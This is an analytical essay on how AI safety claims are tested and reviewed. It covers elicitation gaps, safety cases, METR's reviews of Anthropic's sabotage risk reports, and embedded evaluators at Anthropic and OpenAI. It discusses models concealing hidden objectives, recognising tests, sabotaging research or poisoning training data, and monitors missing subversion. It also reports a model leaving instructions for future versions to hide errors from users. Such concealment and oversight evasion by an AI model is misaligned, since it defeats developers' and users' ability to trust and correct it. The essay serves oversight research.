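When the claim is that a model lacks a dangerous skill, a "clean" trial is one in which the model failed at the task. A developer that wants this result can get it by testing badly. A developer may also test badly by accident, because good elicitation takes skilled staff, money and time. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test brought out and what the model could do with the best elicitation. Repeating the test does not close this gap, because a thousand failures with a poor prompt and no tools put a tight bound on the model's success rate only under those conditions.

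Medical researchers have a similar problem when a trial reports no serious side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The same questions apply to AI tests, but an evaluator can also estimate how much the testers missed.

An evaluator could measure how well a testing team finds hidden skills by preparing models with known skills that do not appear in ordinary use, then asking the team to find them without saying which models have them. Suppose the team finds 18 of 20. If it then finds nothing in the real model, that result is about ten times as probable if the skill is absent as if it is present. With only 20 trials, though, the team's true detection rate could be as low as 72%, which would reduce that ratio to about 3.6. Both ratios assume that real skills are no harder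 to find than planted ones, but they probably are harder to find.

Evaluators can also check whether a model's success rate rises as they put more effort into the test. If the rate is still climbing when the money runs out, the test hasn't found the model's limit. The claim that the model can't do the task is much stronger if the rate stays at zero even with ten times the computing power, better tools and hints from an expert. Training the model on examples of the task is an even tougher check, because it can bring out skills that prompting misses. None of these tests sets a strict upper limit on what the model can do, since somebody may later invent a better method.

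A safety margin allows for tests that understate what a model can do. Changing two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, so the earlier tests had measured only about a third of what the model could do. An evaluator worried about a similar gap in a test of dangerous skills could require the model to score below a third of the level that would cause concern. The right margin depends on how much the scores of past models rose after release, when outsiders had more time to work on them. Developers could publish this history at little risk.

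Two teams working separately can estimate how many flaws remain in a safeguard. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws. If it also found half of all the flaws, there are about 30 in total. The teams found 25 between them, so about five remain. The true number remaining is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones. Littlewood and Strigini described the same effect in software, where programs that separate teams write for the same job tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

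### Can behaviour rule out a hidden objective?

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that no test of outputs, however good, can establish that a model has no hidden objective. They note that laws and guidelines increasingly call for evidence about such properties, while most evaluators see only what a model does. A model that hides an objective throughout a test leaves the same record as a model that has none, so evaluators cannot tell the two apart from the record.

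A safety claim is called fragile if an independent party cannot reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if the structure of the evidence does not support inferring the claim from it. A fragile claim may still be true. Many claims are fragile only because the developer keeps the model and logs to itself, and better access would fix that. But if the structure of the evidence does not support the claim, the claim would remain fragile even if the developer published every transcript.

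Seth and Sankarapu also rated 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, and found none under which outsiders could check every kind of claim with the access they normally get. These ratings are rougher than the paper's argument, because Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 against the primary texts and acknowledge that the ratings depend partly on what they think an outsider should be able to obtain.

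In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) states the central argument mathematically. If two hypotheses about a model predict exactly the same distribution of test results, the likelihood ratio between them is 1 however many tests are run, so no analysis of those results can separate them. Santos-Grueiro adds that the model need not be scheming. A model that learned good behaviour only for inputs that look like tests would produce the same record.

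The impossibility result is correct, but it assumes that a model conceals its hidden objective perfectly, and whether today's models can do so is an empirical question. If a model with a hidden objective would reveal it in one test out of 1,000, then 3,000 clean tests give a likelihood ratio of about 20 in favour of the model having no such objective, which is substantial evidence. If it would reveal the objective only once in a million tests, the ratio is 1.003, which is almost no evidence. Behavioural tests can therefore count against a poorly concealed objective but not a perfectly concealed one, and they cannot show which of these the evaluator should worry about.

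Seth and Sankarapu want developers to supply evidence from inside the model as well. They propose a pilot in which an independent verifier reproduces three results:

- a linear probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity and predicts, for example, whether a prompt will lead it to refuse;
- activation patching, in which researchers replace part of that activity and see whether the behaviour changes, to find out which components cause it;
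- a comparison of the model before and after safety training, to see whether the mechanism arose during that training.

An independent body would set minimum scores beforehand. The verifier would work inside secure hardware that keeps the model's weights sealed, and would publish the outcome even if the results did not reproduce. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and small-scale patching are feasible now for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but they call the full programme aspirational for models above about 400 billion.

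The evidence that such methods work is promising but limited. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which probes detected 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Researchers could measure this because they knew which responses were deceptive. With an undiscovered objective, nobody has labelled examples to check the probe against, so it is again unclear whether the test resembles the real case. The pilot also covers only claims that a verifier can decide on a held-out set, such as a claim that the model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. Verifying such claims would be useful, but the claim that a model has no hidden objective cannot be decided this way.

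Seth and Sankarapu discuss several objections, and they consider the most serious to be that internal evidence could be just as fragile as behavioural evidence and only look more scientific. They answer that three separate lines of evidence are harder to fake than one. A developer could still train a model to do well on all three, however. They also sensibly concede that if the pilot fails, governments should ask developers to prove less.

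Another objection is that AI could manage with tests and structured safety arguments, as aviation and medicine do. The reply is that engineers know much more about how aircraft and medical devices fail, and that physics or chemistry limits what those products can do. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly credit aircraft safety mostly to knowledge of the design.

A third objection comes from researchers who would restrict and monitor a model so that it could do little damage whatever its objectives were. Seth and Sankarapu reply that this answers a different question from the one regulators ask. But regulators mostly want to prevent harm, so they might do better to change their question. People can test whether monitors catch a model that is trying to misbehave, at least for the kinds of misbehaviour they think of.

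Seth and Sankarapu agree that ordinary testing is still often adequate for narrow claims with moderate stakes, such as claims about bias, robustness to specified inputs or the presence of a capability. They praise Singapore's AI Verify toolkit for keeping mostly to such claims. A firm that wants to know whether a model misreads fewer than 1% of its invoices can draw 300 at random and check them. This test is adequate because the sample comes from real use, a clerk can recognise a mistake, and an occasional error does little harm. If the firm changes its invoices or the developer changes the model, the firm can repeat the test in an afternoon.

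### Proofs instead of tests

A mathematical proof covers every case, so it doesn't require a sample of trials or the assumption that trials resemble real use. Supporters of "Guaranteed Safe AI" hope to prove that an AI system's actions stay within limits, using a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a formal statement of what counts as harm. Such a proof could in principle support the one-in-a-billion claims that testing cannot support.

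Bloomfield and Rushby call these proposals speculative. Littlewood and Strigini had already identified two difficulties with proofs about conventional software. The first is that people and programs make mistakes in proofs. Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to reduce this problem greatly, and Lean and similar checkers have since done so. The second difficulty remains: a proof applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Reviewers of the Riemann proof had to check that the file stated the right theorem, but they had an agreed definition to compare it with. Nobody has an agreed formal definition of helping someone to build a weapon, or a mathematical model of everything a person might do with an answer.

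Proofs are more practical for the simpler software around a model. Engineers may be able to prove that a program passes on only commands from an approved list, whatever the model outputs. Bloomfield and Rushby favour this approach, with layers of simpler, better understood guards so that safety depends as little as possible on the AI. It works best when the guard's job is simple. Recognising a dangerous question about biology requires understanding language, so a guard that does this will probably be another AI model, which its developer will have to test.

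## Safety cases and their outside review

Neither tests nor proofs can yet settle most claims about the safety of advanced AI, so a developer has to combine several kinds of evidence and explain why together they are enough. A safety case is a written version of this explanation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies once demonstrated safety by following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that companies could follow these rules without examining the safety of their systems as a whole.

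A safety case has to be about the outcome, so a developer that lists its tests or shows that it followed its own policy must also explain why those tests or that policy keep the risk acceptable. The developer normally writes the case, somebody else reviews it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide, for example, whether to allow a release. All of them start by assuming that the system is unsafe, so the developer bears the burden of persuasion as well as the burden of production.

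### Building a small safety case

A safety case consists of an objective, claims that together imply the system meets it, evidence for each claim, and a scope (the conditions under which the argument holds). Buhl and colleagues sketch an "inability argument", in which the developer claims that a model lacks the capability to cause serious harm even if it tries. Their example objective is a chance below one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. By the rule of three, no feasible test could support that figure directly. They do not claim that their sketch is sufficient.

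Suppose a developer chooses a more modest objective: for a year after release, a model running on the developer's own servers will not give novices serious help with a dangerous laboratory task, X. "Serious help" might mean making a novice at least twice as likely to succeed as one with only a search engine. The argument needs about six premises.

| Premise | Evidence | Can an outsider check it? |
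|---|---|---|
| 1. Novices get stuck at three hard stages of X, and help elsewhere matters little | Interviews with experts, past attempts | Yes, by asking other experts, perhaps in confidence |
| 2. On tests of those stages, the model scores below a level fixed in advance | Test results | Yes, with access to the model and the questions |
| 3. A model below that level gives no serious help | Trials in which novices attempt a harmless version of X with earlier models | Partly: outsiders could repeat the trials, at high cost |
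| 4. The testers brought out the best the model can do | Records of the prompts, tools and training they tried | Mostly the developer's word, unless outsiders can train the model themselves |
| 5. Customers get the model the team tested, or a weaker one | Deployment records | The developer's word |
| 6. Better prompts and tools will not lift the model above the level within a year | How far earlier models' scores rose after release | Partly: old scores may be public, but planned upgrades are not |

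If premise 4 is false, an outsider could confirm the test scores and still learn little, because the low scores would reflect poor testing. Premise 6 limits the scope of the case. Buhl and colleagues suggest a buffer that covers a year of improvements in prompting and software, plus some further training. Once improvements use up the buffer, the developer has to write a new case.

An argument with many premises can be much weaker than any one of them. If each of the six premises is 95% likely to be true, and they are independent, the chance that all six are true is only about 74%. For 99% confidence in the whole argument, each premise would have to be about 99.8% likely. Even if outsiders made the other four premises practically certain, the two that rest on the developer's word would limit the chance that all six are true to about 90%. If any premise is false, the argument no longer shows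 that the model is safe, though the model may still be safe.

### Defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason why a step in an argument might fail. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished rebutting defeaters, which are evidence that the conclusion is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. If an outside team got a high score from the model, that would rebut premise 2. If the model scored badly because it refused to answer, that would be an undercutting defeater, because the scores would be accurate but would not show that the model lacked the knowledge. A user who got past the refusals might still get serious help.

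A reviewer who checks only whether the evidence is accurate will miss flaws in the reasoning built on it. The reviewer should also go through the argument step by step, write down how each step could fail, and ask the developer to answer each point with evidence. For example, a model might score poorly on a test of dangerous abilities because it refused to answer, not because it lacked the ability. The developer could address this by testing a version trained not to refuse. If the reviewer replied that this training could have damaged the model's abilities, the developer could show that its scores on harmless laboratory questions had not fallen. This could go on for a long time, so the reviewer has to concentrate on the possible failures that are both likely and serious, and list those that remain unresolved.

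Companies often leave out the step that corresponds to premise 3. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety practices of AI companies, examined reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). He found that the companies usually did not explain why their results implied safety, even though the scores often looked high, especially on tests about biological weapons and hacking. He also thought that the companies' tests understated what their models could do, and that the companies published too little for outsiders to tell by how much. If a company doesn't state how scores relate to danger, a reviewer can't challenge its reasoning on that step and can only point out that the step is missing.

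### Looking for evidence of safety

The main criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them set out to reach a particular conclusion. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will interpret ambiguous evidence as support. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. Engineers who analyse hazards instead assume that the system can cause an accident and try to find out how. Buhl and colleagues cite Leveson among critics who think that safety cases can give a false sense of assurance.

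The standard example is the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft. In September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the fleet only a few years earlier, but had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case should have exposed the design's dangerous features. He blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, which led people to treat the safety case as mere paperwork.

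Defenders of safety cases argue that an independent reviewer can correct the author's bias, but this works only if the reviewer has the time, the access and a reason to look for mistakes. On the Nimrod project, Haddon-Cave found that the independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, had approved the work without checking it properly.

Another remedy is to require counter-arguments. Anthropic does some of this internally, with a "stress-testing" team that writes a critical review of the company's report. Authors can still list objections without acting on them. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report Anthropic published that August, Mowshowitz complained that the company conceded versions of his objections at several points but did not change its conclusions.

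This is harder when the developer states its standard in advance. If the developer had fixed the passing score in premise 2 before testing, it could not have decided afterwards that a higher score was still reassuring. The developer should also state which findings would change its conclusion.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although practitioners mostly think they do. Leveson worried about practitioners' bias, so their approval is weak evidence. Still, a written argument gives a reviewer specific steps to question. Anthropic's risk reports, which closely resemble safety cases, show what can happen when a reviewer does so.

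### The first two sabotage reviews

In October 2025, Anthropic published Bowman, Wagner and colleagues' *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would help cause a catastrophe by acting on its own against its developer's wishes. They put this risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". They argued mainly that the model was unreliable at complex tasks, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. They also examined nine routes to catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of later models.

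METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on Anthropic's unredacted report, the stress-testing team's draft review, sample data from behavioural tests and written answers to METR's questions. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions the review relied on, including that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous skill. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had completed only one interview by publication. That employee's account did not differ substantially from the answers.

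One of METR's questions led Anthropic to revise parts of the report. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can read it. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, a model may learn to stop writing it down, and clean reasoning is then weaker evidence of good intentions. Anthropic first told METR that the amount of such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that it may not have been. The first answer may have been an honest mistake, but nobody outside the company could have discovered it from the model's behaviour.

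METR agreed that the risk was low, but its final review still listed three significant and nine minor objections. Two of the significant ones were undercutting defeaters, which challenge the step from evidence to conclusion. Anthropic had argued that the model could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks, but having a harmful goal or recognising a test might be simple enough to need no written reasoning. The third was that Anthropic had not explained how difficult it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or poison training data.

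METR also gave little weight to experiments in which auditors found bad behaviour that researchers had planted in a model. The planted behaviour was common and easy to trigger, so finding it showed little about whether Anthropic would catch something rarer or more subtle. METR still accepted the conclusion, partly because Opus 4 was not very capable. That was reasonable for Opus 4, but it would not justify accepting a safety case with the same gaps for a much stronger model.

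An earlier draft of METR's review contained six significant and 17 minor objections. Anthropic had addressed many of them by the final version, which also raised some new ones. Anthropic made no changes to the review and agreed to link to it.

In February 2026, Anthropic published a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, and again put the risk at very low but not negligible. METR again saw an unredacted version. In March, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. Its main concern was that Opus 4.6 might have recognised Anthropic's behavioural tests as tests. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that these tests had not caught, and suspected there was more.

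Anthropic sent METR a revised report on 3 March. METR reviewed both versions and advised readers to use its review of the first, because that review described the report as METR had originally received it. Publishing a review of the original version is useful because readers who see only a verdict on the corrected version cannot tell how good the developer's argument was before anyone checked it.

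METR also admitted that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This track record is fair evidence that the model had no spectacular hidden abilities, since users would probably have found some. But it is weaker evidence about sabotage, which a model would try to hide, and it resembles the Nimrod's track record of 30 years of flying. It also became available only after the release, too late to inform the decision to release the model.

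### A survey of 16 employees

METR's next review, in May 2026, covered a different part of Anthropic's case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated February, argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. It used AI research as an early indicator for the other fields and argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

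For its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR had access to the survey questions, summaries of conversations with some of the respondents, and private information about how Anthropic monitored its own pace of research. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero.

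Five of the 16 initially gave some other answer. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Going back only to the people with worrying answers can bias a survey even if nobody pressures them. Suppose one person in five would change their answer when asked again, for reasons unrelated to the model. Asking only the five again would produce about one switch towards low risk and miss the roughly two switches the other way that would come from asking the other 11.

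Anthropic also told employees in the survey's title and introduction that it would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and the table with the crucial question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR considered the wording a minor problem, though it is close to what Leveson described. METR doubted that employees can judge accurately what AI does for their work, because software developers had found this difficult in its own earlier experiments.

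METR raised two objections to the argument itself. First, Anthropic had given no explicit argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous kinds of research. Second, even if Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, AI could speed it up dramatically while people still chose the direction, for example by doing all the engineering, running the experiments and analysing the results.

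Anthropic had also reported that none of the five participants believed the model met the threshold, but it had counted one who never directly answered the question as a no. It told METR this in correspondence, and METR expected it to correct the report. METR published one review of the original report and another that took the expected correction into account. Anthropic redacted nothing, although its agreement with METR also allowed it to veto publication.

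### Agreeing with a claim and finding it supported

In May, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish this. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone. Anthropic's private information helped but was not enough to persuade METR. It was persuaded by its own tests of Opus 4.6 and by months of public use without a credible report that the model had automated any dangerous field of research.

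A reviewer can have good reason to accept a developer's claim even if the developer hasn't proved it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer starts out 90% confident that the risk is very low and will approve the claim at 99%. The developer's report has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises the reviewer's confidence to about 93%. Outside tests and public use have a ratio of 20, which raises it to 99.6%. The reviewer should now agree with the developer, but only because of the outside evidence. If a regulator had asked before the release whether the developer had proved its claim, the right answer would have been no.

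The difference becomes important with the next model, because a reviewer can learn much less about it from the old model's tests and public record, while the developer can reuse the same survey and argument. A headline that an independent reviewer "agrees that the risk is very low" leaves out whether the developer's method would have revealed a high risk. Reviewers should therefore publish verdicts on both the conclusion and whether the developer's method supports it, as METR did. Decision-makers who rely on that method should pay more attention to the second verdict.

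### Acceleration before full automation

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had doubled the pace of its AI research, the threshold set in its policy. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its directors, could have requested an outside review of the report. Mowshowitz noted that it had not, and thought it should at least do so next time. According to Mowshowitz's summary in October, METR assessed the report and questioned its methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

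Anthropic also let METR study its pace of research, using internal test scores and staff interviews. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best estimate in November was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, but the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* added that the estimate applied to "well specified tasks" and that METR's team had some disagreements.

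A range from 1.3 to 3 cannot show whether Anthropic had crossed the line. In a safety case the developer has the burden of persuasion, so Anthropic should act as if it had reached the line. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who went further and thought the company had already crossed the line, based on reading the study and Anthropic's policy.

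Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied the day METR published the study. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. He promised a report on where the company stood relative to its policy. After releasing Mythos 5.2 that month, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold.

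McCandlish also noted METR's finding that AI could not yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. Research had therefore sped up a great deal without being fully automated. In May, METR had accused Anthropic of overlooking this possibility. METR may still have been right then that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk. But a developer that repeated the February argument for its newer models would miss the acceleration, even though it could truthfully report that those models had not fully automated research.

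## What outside evaluators may see and publish

Evaluators can test only the claims their access allows, and their contracts limit what they can publish. Access and contract terms both changed quickly in 2026. In January, Brundage and colleagues observed that most outside assessments still relied on publicly available information and products. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had defined third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models. By autumn, some evaluators' agreements also covered training records and conversations with staff.

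The table lists six kinds of access, roughly in order of how much the developer has to open up.

| What the evaluator can use | Claim it can test | What it still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Customers get the advertised ability; safeguards stop known attacks | That the developer will not change the product |
| An unreleased model, or one with its safeguards off | The model lacks a dangerous skill | That customers will get this model or a weaker one |
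| The model's full written reasoning, its internals, and permission to train it | The model was not holding back or reacting to the test | That these methods would have exposed it |
| Private reports and written answers | The public argument matches the private one | That the documents are accurate |
| Training records and logs of internal use | Training did not reward bad behaviour; the model has not misbehaved at work | That the records are complete |
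| Staff interviews and internal messages | The company followed its policy; the records omit nothing important | That staff speak freely |

An evaluator can have a later kind of access without the earlier ones. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could question the company's argument, but they added no tests of their own.

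Talking to staff is useful because evaluators can ask only for records they know about. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said employees "help you find your blind spots".

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels, which differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. At level 1, which they considered the most advanced practice in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. They may have to accept the company's word that it will release the version they tested. Level 2 auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and look at the company as a whole. They can check a statement against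 the underlying records, but they still have to assume that the records are genuine and complete.

Level 3 auditors take even less for granted. Only level 4 auditors can rule out deception serious enough to matter, which implies that a determined company might still fool a level 3 auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for frontier developers generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They do not think levels 3 and 4 are feasible yet.

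Every audit now available depends to some extent on the company's good faith. Assuming good faith is reasonable when the worry is that engineers overlooked something, but not when the worry is that the company is hiding something. Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true, for example because the developer has changed the model.

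### From pledges to contracts

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". That summer, agents running on OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and public concern was high.

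The companies were less generous in the negotiations that followed. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic had softened its position towards some evaluators. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

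The sources were anonymous, but Reuters had also seen an existing contract under which an evaluator could not publish confidential information without the developer's consent. A developer with that right has little need to approve the text as well, because most of what an evaluator learns inside the company is confidential.

The companies reasonably feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. The negotiators discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR later reached agreements with both companies, so any such bar must apply to individuals, not whole organisations.

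More than 200 researchers signed a public letter calling for evaluators to have independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On 14 October METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose any redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms for evaluators the next day.

### Anthropic's three tiers

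Reuters described three tiers of outside evaluator at Anthropic. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. One of them, SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Middle-tier evaluators see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions. The top tier, which so far includes only METR, has similar publication rights and gets access close to an employee's.

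Six METR staff have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The METR staff may not see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture.

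Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that it defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was redacted. The review by Jurkovic and colleagues, published five days after the announcement, was still covered by older terms that let Anthropic veto or redact any part of it, although Anthropic did neither.

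METR's terms come close to what Amodei promised, but SecureBio's do not, so readers of a report on Anthropic need to know which tier its evaluators were in. A favourable report that Anthropic could have blocked is selected evidence, even if everything in it is true, because an unfavourable one might not have been published.

Anthropic compared the arrangement with bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that large banks get whole teams of examiners, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with documents. Krell's objection is a good one against treating METR's work as a full audit. But six people can test a few specific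 claims well, especially if they choose which records to open and Anthropic does not know their choice in advance.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* described their tasks. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of alignment after training. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish findings.

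METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. METR will set its own priorities within that run and search for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on another test of the monitors.

Apollo Research will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will study subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims it will assess:

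- training did not give models an incentive for subversion;
- strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) do not elicit it;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Apollo needs different evidence for each claim. To assess the claim about incentives, it can search training records for cases in which a model was rewarded for deceiving someone. The claim about red teaming depends on behavioural tests, which a model might recognise as tests. The claim about internal use concerns the past, so complete logs could in principle settle it. In practice nobody can read all the logs, so people rely on monitors to flag the suspicious parts. If the monitors catch 80% of attempts and have flagged 40, they probably missed about ten more. Apollo therefore has to find out how well the monitors detect subversive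 reasoning before it can judge how strongly a lack of flags supports the claim.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI had earlier found GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors from users.

Apollo's access is limited to the agreed claims and to particular models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable. It may also ask Apollo to redact confidential information from its two planned reports, including evidence behind the conclusions, but again not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. These rules are sensible, but when a document is both confidential and embarrassing, outsiders will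 not be able to tell why OpenAI removed it.

A more unusual term covers what OpenAI employees tell Apollo. Apollo cannot publish such a statement unless OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from careless remarks by employees who have the facts wrong. An attestation also makes it harder for OpenAI to deny the statement later. But it adds no independent evidence, and OpenAI has the least reason to attest to the remarks that outsiders would find most interesting.

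Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to attest to a remark. Readers can infer less from a refusal if OpenAI often refuses for innocent reasons. Suppose one remark in five is damaging, and OpenAI refuses to attest to half of the damaging ones. If it refuses only 5% of the harmless ones, a refusal raises the chance that the remark was damaging from 20% to 71%. If it instead refuses 30% of the harmless ones, because they contain trade secrets, the chance rises only to 29%.

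The table compares Apollo's terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and practices | Four claims, for agreed models and periods |
| Contact with staff | Staff may talk to METR much as they would to a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds on technical, security or intellectual property grounds |
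| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions |
| What the evaluator may say about redactions | Whether they were justified | How they affect the conclusions |

If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would probably deter someone who wanted to report a problem quietly. Von Arx complained that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied in a statement to NPR that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also pointed out that assessors could ask to speak to other employees.

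Mowshowitz thought that OpenAI deserved credit for choosing credible partners and worthwhile questions without being forced to, but that the terms did not meet Altman's pledge. That seems right. Apollo may well have enough access to test its four claims, but an employee can read the company's messages and talk to any colleague without asking permission. Mowshowitz also noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September, and did not mention Altman's pledge. The accord is easier to satisfy because it calls for independent evaluation without saying how evaluators should work.

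### Measuring the speed of research

METR's study of research speed at Anthropic began before the September pledges and ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They also held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

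Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index measures progress by combining scores from many benchmarks on one scale. From October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval does not cover every source of uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that other analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. The result also depends on the period used for comparison, and METR acknowledged that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. For example, if scores rose by 10 points a year in that period and 19 points a year since, the ratio is 1.9, but measured against a normal rate of 13 points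 a year it would be about 1.5.

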